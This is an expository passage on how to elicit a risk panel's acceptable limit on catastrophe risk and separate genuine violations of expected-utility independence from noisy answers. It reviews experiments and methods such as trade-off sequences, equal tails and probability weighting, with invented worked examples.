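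### What an elicitation protocol has to show

The analyst needs evidence that each respondent's utilities stay the same when the probabilities in the question change and when a sure option is added or removed. For a limit on catastrophe risk, this means calculating u(S) separately from each question and comparing the results. Averaging the answers first would hide inconsistencies, since 0.4% and 9.6% average to a plausible 5%.

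The protocol should include at least the sure-option question and two or three versions in which catastrophe follows if the decision doesn't take effect. Values of r such as 0.95, 0.5 and 0.25 would cover the range over which the predicted limits change most. The 0.95 version is the easiest to take seriously, because a 5% background risk resembles situations that regulators might face. At r = 0.25, the 75% chance of unavoidable catastrophe may lead some respondents to stop caring about the choice.

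Dean's (2017) lecture slides, *Violations of Expected Utility*, use the same idea with money. Alongside the usual choices between $8 and a chance of $10, Dean adds one between a 95% chance of $8 and a 76% chance of $10. The ratio is still 0.8, but neither option is certain. A respondent who switches to the $10 option as soon as 100% becomes 95% is reacting to certainty itself. If she switches only when the chances fall to 25% and 20%, a preference for certainty can't fully explain her choices.

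The common consequence effect also occurs without a sure option. Tversky and Kahneman cite an experiment by the economist Drazen Prelec in which most respondents preferred a 2% chance of $20,000 to a 1% chance of $30,000. Most also preferred a 1% chance of $30,000 combined with a 32% chance of $20,000 to a 34% chance of $20,000. The second choice adds a 32% chance of $20,000 to both options of the first, yet the majority preference reversed. A protocol that only avoids sure options would not detect violations like this, so at least one common consequence pair should have no sure option on either side. In the threshold problem, the analyst can create such a pair by reserving a small fixed chance of catastrophe, say 5%, in every option.

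A respondent who remembers saying "5%" may repeat it to look consistent, so the analyst should put unrelated questions between the linked ones and vary their order across the panel. It also helps to find each limit through a series of choices. Tversky and Kahneman showed their students seven sure amounts at a time, had them choose between each amount and the gamble, and then repeated this with a narrower range, rather than asking them to name an amount. A computer rejected answers that contradicted each other within a series. An analyst could do the same with seven chances of catastrophe spaced by a roughly constant ratio, such as 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 3%, because steps of one percentage point would miss every limit below 1%.

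The record for each respondent should give her limit, and the u(S) it implies, for every value of r and for both kinds of shared outcome. If the values agree, the analyst has reason to use the limit where background risks differ from those in the original question, though loss aversion may still have shifted all of them together. Limits that rise as r falls point to the usual kind of probability weighting, while limits that vary without a pattern may come from a respondent who is tired or guessing. People seldom answer the same question identically twice, so the protocol should repeat some questions word for word to show how large a difference must be to count as a violation.

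## Telling a real violation from a noisy answer

Repeating a question word for word can reveal a lot of noise. In *Common ratio and common consequence effects arise from true preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues (2024) had 115 students in Zurich make each of 18 choices between gambles eleven times. Twelve of the choices tested for the common ratio and common consequence effects. On those, a student gave the same answer all eleven times in only 42% of cases, and every student was inconsistent at least once. The gambles were over small sums of money, and a panel member answering questions about catastrophes will probably be less consistent. If her limit moves from 2% to 5% between questions, the analyst has to work out whether it would also have moved if the same question had been repeated.

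### How noise alone can produce the effect

Noise does more than scatter answers in both directions. It can produce a common ratio effect in people who satisfy expected utility exactly. Let d be the expected utility of the safer option minus that of the riskier one, measured in units of the person's noise. In the logistic model, a common description of noisy choice, she takes the safer option with probability

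P(safer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

If the difference in expected utility, d, is 1, she takes the safer option 73% of the time. Dividing all the chances of winning by four reduces d to 0.25, but her errors in attention and arithmetic are as large as before, so she takes the safer option only 56% of the time. If 100 people like her answer both questions independently, about 32 will take the safer option first and the riskier one second, and only about 15 will do the opposite. That looks like a systematic violation of independence, even though each person's preference is the same in both choices.

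The direction of the apparent effect depends on the question. If d = −1, the person prefers the riskier option, and the share of safer choices rises from 27% to 44% when the chances shrink. In the earlier threshold example, u(S) = 0.95, the decision takes effect with probability r, and catastrophe follows if it does not, so holding back is better than deploying by r(p − 0.05). As r falls, a respondent with a limit of 5% will therefore seem to grow more lenient if the analyst tests her at p = 10%, and stricter at p = 1%.

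Finding her limit avoids most of this problem, because the difference is zero at the limit whatever the value of r. But the same error in utility shifts her stated limit 1/r times as far as it would at r = 1. Suppose her answers at r = 1 are normally distributed around 5% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. At r = 0.25, the standard deviation becomes 8 points. The median is still 5%, but about a quarter of the distribution now lies below zero, and she can't give a negative probability. If she says 0% in those cases, her average answer rises to 6.3%. An analyst comparing averages would see a small common ratio effect that isn't there, so he should compare medians.

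### Valuations in place of choices

*Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to money. In a paired valuation, the analyst might first ask what certain amount is as good as an 80% chance of $30, and later what amount, won with a 25% chance, is as good as a 20% chance of $30. Under expected utility, both amounts solve u(m) = 0.8u(30), so they should be equal. Someone with a real common ratio preference names a larger amount the second time.

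In an online experiment with 900 participants, McGranaghan and colleagues found no evidence of a systematic common ratio preference. They then gave the same people paired choices and showed how noise could produce the common ratio effect in individuals without the preference. But participants varied considerably, and those whose valuations suggested a common ratio preference were more likely to show the effect in their choices.

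In the appendix to an earlier version of their paper, McGranaghan and colleagues work out how much noise can shift a mixed group's answers. Suppose half the group prefers the safer option in both choices and half prefers the riskier one. Those who prefer the safer option always take it in the first choice but pick at random in the second. Those who prefer the riskier option pick at random in the first choice but always take it in the second. Then 75% of the group takes the safer option in the first choice and 25% in the second, although nobody's preference has changed. More generally, if everyone chooses what they prefer at least half the time, noise can lower the share of safer choices by up to 50 percentage points. In Kahneman and Tversky's classic pair of choices, the share fell by 45 points, so noise could in principle explain the fall.

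McGranaghan and colleagues found only six earlier common ratio studies that used valuations in any form. In one, by Castillo and Eil, participants on average considered $3.95 for certain as good as a 40% chance of $10. Halving both chances, to 50% and 20%, gave an average of $3.98, and quartering them, to 25% and 10%, gave $4.41, a modest shift in the usual direction.

Comparing average valuations works if noise adds to the amount a person names and cancels out over many answers. McGranaghan and colleagues acknowledge that if the noise affects utility instead, and the person is averse to risk, the comparison is biased towards finding a common ratio preference. The alternative is to count how many people name a larger amount the second time. Under expected utility, half of the people should do so, provided that the noise in the two answers is jointly symmetric.

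### What the noise acts on

Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that the claim that paired choices are biased depends on one model, in which noise of the same size affects the overall value of every gamble. They consider this a poor model of someone who satisfies expected utility. In their example, a person's utility is 8 for $10 and 12 for $30, and noise moves the value of each option by up to 1 in either direction. She never chooses a certain $10 over a 90% chance of $30, because their values are 8 and 10.8 and the noise is too small to reverse that order. When both chances are divided by four, she chooses the worse option 21% of the time.

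They prefer the random expected utility model of the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer. In this model, the noise is in how much a person values each outcome when she chooses, and she weights those values by their probabilities, as expected utility requires. Dividing the probabilities by four divides both the noise and the difference in expected utility by four, so a person who chose the safer option 73% of the time would still choose it 73% of the time. A fall to 56% would be a real violation.

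Members of a risk panel seem likely to produce both kinds of noise, the first by misreading a table and the second by changing their minds about how bad the catastrophe would be. Repeating questions can help to tell the two apart, because only the first makes a respondent's limits scatter more widely as r falls.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid propose a test that works under either model. It counts a violation only when the majority choice reverses. The logistic respondent passes, since 73% and 56% are both more than half. They prove that the test is unbiased under a wide range of noise models, and that average valuations can take almost any values under expected utility, given suitable risk aversion and symmetric noise.

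The majority test finds the common ratio effect in 41% of 143 earlier experimental designs and its reverse in 7%. In the 2024 choice data from McGranaghan and colleagues, it finds each in 10%. The choice of questions explains some of this difference. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated the choices of a person who weights probabilities, and the effect appeared in only 383 of 3,645 combinations of prizes and chances. In all 383, the certain prize was between 0.8 and 1.2 times the expected value of the gamble.

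Another simulation compared the majority test with the rule that allows noise to explain shifts of up to 50 points. The simulated people again weighted probabilities, so their preferences violated expected utility. The 50-point rule detected the violation in 3 of 10,000 runs, and the majority test detected it in 9,727. An analyst who allows for every conceivable pattern of noise will therefore find almost no violations, even where they exist.

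The majority test suits one person who answers the same questions many times. It is less convincing for a group asked once, because it treats the majority as evidence of a shared preference, and there is no shared preference in the 75% and 25% example. It also misses shifts that don't cross 50%, so someone who holds back 95% of the time in one version and 55% in the other would pass.

### Evidence from response times

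Alós-Ferrer and colleagues separated preference from noise by timing the answers. People choose faster, and make fewer errors, when they clearly prefer one option. For each student and pair of gambles, the researchers checked whether the student had chosen one option within t seconds at least as often as the other, for every time t. If so, any model that fits the data and belongs to a very broad family must give that option at least as much utility as the other, whatever the shape of the noise.

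The condition is stricter than requiring a majority. One student chose the riskier gamble in 6 of 11 repetitions, but the timing condition failed, so the researchers drew no conclusion about the student's preference. On average, they could establish a student's preference in 89% of the pairs. The following table gives the share of students who preferred the riskier gamble, among those whose preferences the researchers could establish in both choices of a test.

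| Test | With a sure option | Without a sure option |
|---|---|---|
| Common ratio, set I | 8.5% | 60.6% |
| Common ratio, set II | 11.6% | 65.3% |
| Common ratio, set III | 14.4% | 51.6% |
| Common consequence, set IV | 36.9% | 52.4% |
| Common consequence, set V | 33.3% | 31.1% |
| Common consequence, set VI | 34.4% | 52.7% |

The common ratio effect is large in all three sets, while the common consequence effect is smaller and absent from one set. These results are strong evidence that many people really have such preferences, at least for questions like the classic ones. One set, for example, compared 16 Swiss francs for certain with an 80% chance of 21 francs, and a 25% chance of 16 francs with a 20% chance of 21 francs.

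Alós-Ferrer and colleagues agree with McGranaghan and colleagues that the earlier data couldn't rule out noise. But they point out that finding no effect in valuations doesn't show there is none, especially if the noise in valuations isn't symmetric. If noise in choices were symmetric, the timing condition would always hold. It failed in 10.5% of cases in Zurich and 23% to 43% in three other data sets. These failures are a reason to doubt the symmetry assumption, but they don't refute it for valuations because the data were all choices. The condition can also fail by chance with eleven answers per question.

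### Where the effect appears and where it reverses

Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, collected the 143 designs mentioned above from 39 articles, with 14,909 observations. They found the standard effect in 59.4% of the designs, no effect in 30.1% and the reverse effect in 10.5%. These shares are not adjusted for noise. For each design, they also report a statistic devised by the economist John Conlisk, which is positive when standard violations outnumber reverse ones. The 100 logistic respondents described earlier, who all satisfy expected utility, would score about 2.5 on this statistic, well above the usual cut-off for statistical significance.

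Some results are too large for noise to explain. In a study by Leland and colleagues in the review, 137 people chose between $30 for certain and an 80% chance of $40, then chose again with both chances multiplied by the same factor. The number who switched from the safer to the riskier option was 24 at a factor of 0.75, 36 at 0.5, 54 at 0.25 and 87 at 0.05. At 0.05, the share taking the safer option fell from 93% to 31%, a drop of 62 points, which is more than even the 50-point rule allows.

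The format also mattered. In a second presentation, which the review classes as a frequency format, the corresponding numbers were only 3, 6, 11 and 41. Across all designs, Blavatskyy and colleagues found the effect more often when r was low, the middle prize was close to the top prize, the experimenter stated simple probabilities, or the stakes were large but hypothetical.

A threshold question has most of these features. The stakes are enormous and necessarily hypothetical, the status quo may be nearly as good as a successful deployment, and the stricter form of the test uses simple probabilities. If results about money carry over, the effect should be easy to find in a panel. But a small change in the outcomes can reverse it. Blavatskyy asked 93 people to choose between a certain amount and a 75% chance of $40, then to choose again with both chances divided by three. When the certain amount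 was about $35, 14 people showed the standard violation and 6 showed the reverse. When it was about $15, 5 showed the standard violation and 31 showed the reverse.

Jain and Nielsen (2024), in *A Systematic Test of the Independence Axiom Near Certainty*, looked for reversals more broadly. They had people choose between $20 for certain and one of 45 lotteries, spread evenly over the possible ways of dividing the probability among $10, $20 and $30. They then mixed both options with the same third lottery and had people choose again. People who first preferred the certain $20 violated independence 15% of the time. Those who first preferred the risky lottery did so almost 40% of the time, usually by switching to the safer option. The pattern held when Jain and Nielsen replaced the certain $20 with a lottery close to it, changed the lottery used for mixing, lowered the worst prize to zero, and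 controlled for how strongly people preferred one option.

In most earlier experiments, the researchers set the amounts so that most people would take the sure option, which left little chance to see the reverse. A test of a risk limit could repeat this mistake. If every trial value of p is high enough that most of the panel prefers to hold back, the analyst will mainly find people who become more lenient as r falls.

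*Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 combinations of r and the chance of winning the larger prize on 2,102 people recruited online. The same team had run the earlier paired valuations, and this time they did find a common ratio preference in the average valuations. It was absent at the two largest values of r and grew as r fell. The common consequence preference depended instead on the chance of winning the larger prize. It was small when that chance was high and became a substantial reverse preference when that chance was low. Average choices led to the same conclusions as average valuations.

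This result fits badly with the probability weighting described in the previous section, which predicts that a limit rises fastest as soon as r drops below 1. The 2026 experiment also found that people like mixtures. When offered $27 for certain, a 90% chance of $35, or a mixture of the two that gave a 90% chance of $27 and a 9% chance of $35, they tended to value the mixture more highly than expected utility allows. The version of the threshold problem in which the status quo continues if the decision doesn't take effect is a mixture of this kind. A taste for mixtures would raise the limit in that version, whereas probability weighting lowers it. The chance of success in a threshold question is usually well above 90%, where the taste for mixtures was weaker, but an analyst still can't assume that a respondent's answers will move in a particular direction.

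Averages also describe few people well. The most common combination of the three patterns was a common ratio preference, a reverse common consequence preference and a liking for mixtures, but it accounted for only 15% of observations. McGranaghan and colleagues estimate that about half of the variation in valuations reflects real differences in preferences and the rest is noise.

### Repetition, tolerance and sample size

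If there is only time to offer fixed choices, not to search for each respondent's limit, the trial values of p should lie on both sides of the limits the analyst expects. In 2026, McGranaghan and colleagues similarly used pilot data to select choices in which the biases from noise would roughly cancel out.

Both the stakes and r should vary. One version might describe modest benefits from deployment and another very large ones, so that the same person has a strict limit in the first and a lenient one in the second. No respondent has to see every combination. Farres, O'Donoghue and Sprenger planned to cover 189 combinations of probabilities by randomly assigning 30 to each person in a study registered in April 2025 (*A Comprehensive Analysis of the Subproportionality and Risk-Tolerance/Risk-Aversion Properties*).

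Suppose a respondent names her limit five times at r = 1 and five times at r = 0.25. A simple rule is to treat the difference as more than noise only if all five answers in one set are higher than all five in the other. If the two sets come from the same distribution, this happens in 2 of the 252 ways to divide ten different answers into two groups of five, so the chance is about 0.8%. The chance is greater if the answers at r = 0.25 are more scattered. In the worst case, where one set is tightly clustered at the median of the other, it is 1 in 16. With only three answers in each set, the worst case is 1 in 4, which is too high for the rule to be useful.

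Five repetitions at two values of r and two levels of benefit require 20 limits from each person, which is demanding but not unusual. The registered study *Expanding Common-Ratio and Common-Consequence Comparisons* calls for 20 valuations and 20 choices from each of 2,000 people. In Zurich, students made 198 choices in sessions of 45 to 60 minutes, with at least two other choices between any two repetitions. A panel may need more separation between repetitions, because respondents who repeat remembered answers will appear less noisy than they are, and the analyst will mistake noise for violations. A second session on another day would reduce this risk.

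The analyst also needs a tolerance, the largest difference he'll treat as harmless, and he should set it before seeing any answers so that he can't choose one that gives the result he wants. The right tolerance depends on how the regulator will use the limit. If the experts' estimates of the risk range from 2% to 8%, a shift in someone's limit from 4% to 5% will seldom change the decision, while a shift from 1% to 6% often will. A factor of two in either direction might be reasonable in that case.

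Asking each person more times makes the verdict on that person more reliable, but the analyst needs more people to tell whether most shift in the same direction. If 65% of those whose limits shift have higher limits at the lower r, he needs about 85 such people for an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. If the true share is 60%, he needs about 195. He should also expect some false alarms, because chance alone could separate the answers of up to about six in 100 perfectly consistent respondents.

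### A worked example

In this invented data set, five panel members each name their limit five times at r = 1 and five times at r = 0.25. Catastrophe follows if the decision doesn't take effect. The analyst decided beforehand to count a respondent as violating independence if her two medians differ by at least a factor of two and her two sets of answers don't overlap.

| Respondent | Limits at r = 1 (%) | Limits at r = 0.25 (%) | Medians (%) |
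|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 | 2, 4, 5, 8, 12 | 5 and 5 |
| Ben | 0.3, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 | 4, 5, 6, 8, 10 | 0.5 and 6 |
| Chloe | 1, 1, 3, 6, 10 | 2, 5, 7, 10, 20 | 3 and 7 |
| Dev | 10, 10, 12, 15, 15 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 12 and 4 |
| Eva | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2.5 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 2 and 3 |

Ana shows no violation. Her answers are more scattered at r = 0.25, as they would be if noise of constant size affected the value of each option, but the median hasn't moved. Ben shows a clear common ratio effect, since his median limit rises twelvefold and his two sets of answers don't overlap. Dev shows an equally clear reverse effect, since the limit falls to a third. Eva's answers don't overlap either, so her shift is probably real, but a factor of 1.5 is within the tolerance.

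Chloe's median more than doubles, which exceeds the tolerance, but her answers overlap so much that noise could easily explain the difference. The analyst can't call her coherent on this evidence either, so he should record her case as unresolved and ask her more questions.

Three of the five limits rise, one falls and one stays the same. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as three to one would occur 62.5% of the time, so these five people provide no evidence of a general tendency. The average of their medians also barely changes, from 4.5% at r = 1 to 5% at r = 0.25. An analyst who looked only at that average would conclude that the panel was coherent, even though Ben's and Dev's limits both depend heavily on the question.

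Fixed choices would have been just as misleading. Going by the medians, a test at a 1% risk of catastrophe would have flagged only Ben, who refuses that risk at r = 1 and accepts it at r = 0.25. A test at 10% would have flagged only Dev, who accepts that risk at r = 1 and refuses it at r = 0.25. Two analysts could have tested the same five people at these different risks and reported opposite effects.

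## Utility questions that survive violations of independence

In the invented panel, Ben's median limit was 0.5% in one version of the question and 6% in the other. Asking him again would confirm that he violates independence, but it wouldn't show how bad he thinks the catastrophe is, because each answer combines his utilities with the way he treats the stated probabilities. To separate the two, the analyst needs questions in which the probabilities affect every answer in the same way, so that comparing the answers cancels that effect.

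### The trade-off method

The trade-off method of Wakker and Deneffe finds equally spaced utilities by comparing pairs of gambles with the same fixed probability. The respondent adjusts an outcome rather than a probability, so the outcomes must come from a graded scale such as money, years of life or numbers of deaths.

In an invented example, attackers will strike either a country's power grid or its water supply, with a 50% chance of each. A panel member compares two safety plans. Plan A leads to 1,000 deaths from a grid attack and 2,000 from a water attack. Plan B leads to no deaths from a grid attack but more than 2,000 from a water attack. The analyst asks how many deaths from a water attack would make plan B as bad as plan A, and she answers 2,900. He then replaces the 2,000 in plan A with 2,900 and asks again.

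| Question | Plan A, grid attack | Plan A, water attack | Plan B, grid attack | Plan B, water attack (her answer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,900 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 2,900 | 0 | 3,700 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,700 | 0 | 4,400 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 4,400 | 0 | 5,000 |

The two grid outcomes, 1,000 deaths and none, are the reference outcomes and stay the same throughout, so Plan B always saves 1,000 lives if the attackers strike the grid. She says how many deaths from a water attack would cancel that advantage.

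Let p be the probability of a water attack, r the reference outcome of 1,000 deaths and R the reference outcome of none. The starting outcome x₀ is 2,000 deaths, and her answers are x₁, x₂ and so on. Under expected utility, her first answer means that

p·u(x₀) + (1 − p)u(r) = p·u(x₁) + (1 − p)u(R).

Collect the water outcomes on one side and the grid outcomes on the other:

p[u(x₀) − u(x₁)] = (1 − p)[u(R) − u(r)].

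Her second answer gives

p[u(x₁) − u(x₂)] = (1 − p)[u(R) − u(r)].

The right-hand sides are identical. Subtracting one equation from the other and dividing by p leaves

u(x₀) − u(x₁) = u(x₁) − u(x₂).

Each step therefore changes her utility by the same amount. If we assign a utility of 1 to 2,000 deaths and 0 to 5,000 deaths, then 2,900, 3,700 and 4,400 deaths have utilities of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Her steps shrink from 900 deaths to 600 as the toll rises, so an extra death matters more to her when the toll is higher.

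The same subtraction works under rank-dependent utility. The water attack is the worse outcome in both plans and in every question, so its weight is always π = 1 − w(1 − p). Putting π in place of p changes both equations in the same way:

π[u(x₀) − u(x₁)] = (1 − π)[u(R) − u(r)] = π[u(x₁) − u(x₂)].

The weight affects how far apart a respondent's answers are, but not whether they are equally spaced. Consider two people for whom every death counts the same. The first gives the 50% chance a weight of 0.5 and answers 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000. The second has the median weighting function from Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, which gives the worse outcome a weight of about 0.58. The second person's answers are only about 730 deaths apart, but they are still equally spaced, so the analyst correctly finds that both people's utilities are linear in the number of deaths.

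This works only if the water attack remains the worse outcome. If plan A led to 3,000 deaths from a grid attack, the grid attack would be the worse outcome in the first two questions and the better one afterwards, so its weight would change partway through. The analyst avoids this by choosing two reference outcomes that are both better, or both worse, than every outcome in the sequence.

Nobody needs to know the value of p either. The respondent may think the chance of a water attack is 30% or 70%, as long as she doesn't change her mind between questions. Wakker and Deneffe note that the analyst could even say only that the attack will "probably" happen. This is useful for a panel whose members don't believe the experts' probabilities.

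The analyst can also check the sequence by widening the gap between the reference outcomes until the respondent moves from 2,000 deaths to 3,700 in one question. With the same wider gap, she should then move from 2,900 to 4,400 and from 3,700 to 5,000. If she doesn't, and repeating the questions doesn't resolve the conflict, the analyst shouldn't rely on the sequence.

### Disagreement among the standard methods

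Wakker and Deneffe first tried the method on years of life. They asked 54 economics students, psychology students and medical residents to imagine they had one of two diseases, without knowing which, and to choose between two operations. How long they would live depended on both the disease and the operation. The reference outcomes were two and five years, and the sequence started at six. The researchers dropped 13 people, including five who gave contradictory answers and four who could not name a lifespan long enough to answer the last question.

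The remaining 41 gave average answers of 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. The gaps between these answers grow, so an extra year was worth less to people who already had many. The researchers then asked for certainty equivalents, using 50% gambles. Under expected utility, these should have matched the first three trade-off answers, but they averaged 10.1, 15.2 and 21.4 years. Twenty of the participants also gave probability equivalents, which differed from the trade-off answers much more than the certainty equivalents did.

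In the second experiment, Wakker and Deneffe asked 14 finance researchers and 28 economics students to compare investments whose returns depended on the winner of an election. They kept the answers of 36. This time the certainty equivalents did not differ significantly from the trade-off answers. For ten people, all three certainty equivalents were lower than their trade-off answers, and for nine, all three were higher. The probability equivalents were again too high.

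| Outcome | Probability equivalent that fits the trade-off answers | Average, years of life | Average, money | Prediction from the median weighting function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.25 | 0.535 | 0.358 | 0.18 |
| x₂ | 0.50 | 0.698 | 0.563 | 0.65 |
| x₃ | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.793 | 0.93 |

In the life-duration experiment, 14 of the 20 people gave three probability equivalents that were all above the required values, and nobody gave three that were all at or below them. If x₃ were the status quo and x₄ the good deployment, the trade-off answers would imply a 25% limit on the chance of the worst outcome. The average probability equivalent implies 12.5%, so an analyst who asked only the natural question about acceptable risk would set the limit half as high.

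Probability weighting can't explain the whole pattern. The last column shows what someone with the median weighting function would answer if her utilities matched the trade-off sequence. The prediction for x₂ is close to the average for years of life. But people with this function overweight small chances, so their answer for x₁ should be below 0.25. The actual averages were well above that. Wakker and Deneffe suggest that people pay extra attention to the scale they answer on. Someone who has to name a probability may concentrate on the risk and demand better odds.

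Their averages can also be used for a rough version of Hershey and Schoemaker's 1985 test, in which the distortion of a 50% chance should cancel. People considered 15.2 years for certain as good as a 50% gamble between the shortest and longest lifespans in the sequence. If asked what chance of the longest lifespan would make that gamble as good as 15.2 years for certain, they should therefore answer 50%. Linear interpolation between the averages for x₁ and x₂ gives about 65%, and the same calculation for money gives about 55%. These figures are approximate because the groups that answered the two kinds of question were not identical, but they show the kind of gap between certainty and probability equivalents that Hershey and Schoemaker reported.

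These results don't prove that the trade-off answers were correct. Everybody answered the trade-off questions first, so practice or fatigue could have affected the comparison. Sixteen of the 81 people added the same amount each time. An analyst would infer a straight-line utility function from those answers, even if the people giving them were only saving effort. The main reason to trust the method is that its algebra needs weaker assumptions.

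However, if the trade-off answers are right, people's utility for years of life had about the same curvature as their utility for money. They seemed more cautious about life mainly because they departed further from expected utility. Questions about catastrophe also concern lives, so their probability equivalents may be closer to the life-duration results than to the money results.

### Lottery equivalents and equal tails

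The lottery-equivalent method removes the sure option but still asks for a probability. In the threshold problem, it amounts to the common ratio question in which catastrophe follows if the decision doesn't take effect. The analyst offers a chance r of the status quo S, and the respondent names the chance q of the good deployment G that would be exactly as good, with the catastrophe C otherwise in both. With u(C) = 0 and u(G) = 1, expected utility gives u(S) = q/r, but rank-dependent utility gives

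u(S) = w(q)/w(r).

The two weights don't cancel, so removing the sure option in the earlier calculations turned a limit that was too strict into one that was too lenient. Some value of r between 0.5 and 0.9 would have given the correct limit, but the analyst can't tell which without knowing the respondent's weighting function.

Baucells and Villasís (2015), in *Equal Tails*, modify the standard questions so that all the options have the same range of outcomes. One way to do this in the threshold problem is to put a chance t of G and a chance t of C into both options. Holding back then leads to G with probability t, S with probability 1 − 2t and C with probability t. Deploying has the same two tails, but replaces S with a gamble that gives G with probability q and C otherwise. Under rank-dependent utility, the respondent finds the two equally good when

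u(S) = [w(t + (1 − 2t)q) − w(t)] / [w(1 − t) − w(t)].

If w is a straight line between t and 1 − t, the right-hand side is q, even if w curves outside that range. The tails keep the probabilities in the question away from values near 0 and 1, where people's weights usually change fastest.

The median weighting function isn't quite straight in the middle, so some bias remains. The respondent in the earlier calculations, whose utilities support a limit of 5%, would give a limit of about 2.6% with t = 10% and about 3.9% with t = 25%. Both are much closer to 5% than the 0.37% she gives in the sure-option question.

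The first experiment in *Equal Tails* confirmed that the modified certainty-equivalent method gives a less curved utility function. The second compared the trade-off method with three standard methods, each in its original and modified form. The modified certainty equivalents and lottery equivalents gave results consistent with the trade-off method. Baucells and Villasís recommend the modified lottery equivalent for outcomes that people can't express as numbers, which seem to include "the status quo" and "human extinction".

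The tails make very strict limits harder to measure, though. With 10% tails, a respondent whose limit is 0.1% has to tell a 10% chance of catastrophe from a 10.08% chance, and few people could do that reliably. The method suits limits of a few percent better than the stricter limits used for nuclear plants.

### Measuring the weights as well

An analyst who has a trade-off sequence can use it to measure how the respondent weights probabilities. In a procedure the economist Mohammed Abdellaoui published in 2000, the respondent compares an intermediate outcome for certain with a gamble between the best and worst outcomes in the sequence. She names the chance of the best outcome that would make the two options equally good. If the intermediate outcome has a utility of 0.5, the chance she names has a weight of 0.5.

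This last step is a probability-equivalent question, so it may bring back the bias from answering on a probability scale. In *A Parameter-Free Elicitation of the Probability Weighting Function in Medical Decision Analysis*, Bleichrodt and Pinto (2000) avoided this bias by having people name outcomes throughout. They interviewed 51 economics students in two sessions two weeks apart. As in Wakker and Deneffe's experiment, the students imagined having one of two diseases, but here they knew that the two were equally likely. The sequence started from immediate death and had six steps, with reference outcomes of 45 and 55 years of life.

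To find the weight of a 10% chance, for example, the researchers offered a treatment with a 10% chance of x₄ and a 90% chance of x₃. Another treatment raised x₄ to x₅ but lowered x₃ to some outcome z, which the student chose so that the two treatments were equally good. She gains one step of utility with probability p and loses u(x₃) − u(z) otherwise, so

w(p)·(one step) = [1 − w(p)]·[u(x₃) − u(z)].

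If she accepts a fall of a whole step, to x₂, w(p) is 1/2, and if she accepts only half a step, it is 1/3. The outcome z usually lies between two outcomes in the sequence, so the researchers had to estimate its utility, either by drawing a straight line between the two or by fitting a curve.

The median weights for chances of 10%, 50% and 90% were about 0.25, 0.53 and 0.71 with the straight line, and about 0.22, 0.46 and 0.68 with the curve. Both sets show the usual pattern of weights that are too high for small chances and too low for large ones. Bleichrodt and Pinto could not reject the hypothesis that the weights follow a straight line between 10% and 90%, the condition under which equal tails works exactly. With about 50 students, however, they could easily have missed a moderate bend.

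These weights are more evidence that something besides weighting affected Wakker and Deneffe's probability equivalents. Under Abdellaoui's procedure, their life-duration averages would mean that people treated a 53.5% chance as if it were 25%. Bleichrodt and Pinto, who also asked about years of life but never had anyone name a probability, found that people treated a 50% chance roughly as 50%. An analyst who used Abdellaoui's weights to correct a panel's answers might therefore correct for more than weighting. Abdellaoui tried to limit the problem by inferring each probability from a series of choices in mixed order.

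### Combining gains and losses

The trade-off method can measure utilities for gains and for losses separately, but it can't compare a gain with a loss, so it can't measure loss aversion. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2008), in *A tractable method to measure utility and loss aversion under prospect theory*, do this with certainty equivalents. They use one fixed probability for all the gambles over gains and treat its weight δ as an unknown number. If G is the sure amount that is as good as a gamble between x and a smaller gain y, then

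u(G) = δ[u(x) − u(y)] + u(y).

They assume that utility is a power function, u(x) = xᵅ, and choose the values of α and δ that best fit six answers. In four of their gambles, the smaller gain was zero. Under a power function, G is then always the same fraction of x, and many combinations of α and δ produce that fraction. In the other two gambles, the smaller gain was €6,000 or €8,000, which makes it possible to separate curvature (α) from weight (δ).

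The researchers repeat this for losses, then link the utilities for gains and losses by asking which loss would make a gamble between that loss and a given gain as good as getting nothing. In an invented example, a respondent considers an even chance of saving 1,000 people or losing 400 as good as no change. If her utilities are linear for both gains and losses, and she gives both 50% chances the same weight, each life lost counts 2.5 times as much as each life saved.

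In an experiment with 48 graduate students in France, Abdellaoui and colleagues elicited utilities for gains using probabilities of 1/2 and 2/3. When they assumed expected utility, the median power of the utility function was 0.80 at 1/2 and 0.53 at 2/3, so half the top amount would have a utility of 0.57 or 0.69, depending only on the probability in the question. When they also estimated probability weights, the difference was no longer significant.

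The median loss-aversion factor was 2.61, but the middle half of the students ranged from 1.51 to 5.51. Five students refused to risk even a small loss for a gain, so the researchers left them out of this part of the analysis. A risk panel couldn't leave such people out so easily, since they may hold the strictest views about the limit.

The procedure takes 10 to 12 questions, compared with 18 to 20 for a method that Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt published with a colleague in 2007. The older method assumes no particular utility curve, and the analyst can trace an inconsistency to particular choices. The newer procedure fits a curve to the answers, so an odd answer only makes the fit slightly worse. A shifting reference point could still bias the answers, because the researchers found each certainty equivalent by offering sure amounts.

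### Errors along the chain

Each trade-off question uses the previous answer, so an early mistake shifts everything after it. Wakker and Deneffe expected the error in the ninth outcome to be three times as large as in the first, because independent errors accumulate with the square root of their number. Blavatskyy (2006), in *Error Propagation in the Elicitation of Utility and Probability Weighting Functions*, found that the middle of the sequence is the least reliable part. These results are consistent because the analyst assigns utilities of 0 and 1 to the ends, so the accumulated error appears between them.

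If the sequence has n steps and the error in each answer has a standard deviation of σ on the utility scale, the variance of the utility of xᵢ is

i(1 − i/n)σ²/π²,

where π is the weight on the outcome that the respondent adjusts. With four steps and a weight of 0.5, the middle utility has a standard deviation of 2σ. With six steps it has one of about 2.4σ. Raising the probability of the adjusted outcome, from 50% to 70% for example, reduces the error because it raises π. Studies have usually kept to between four and six steps.

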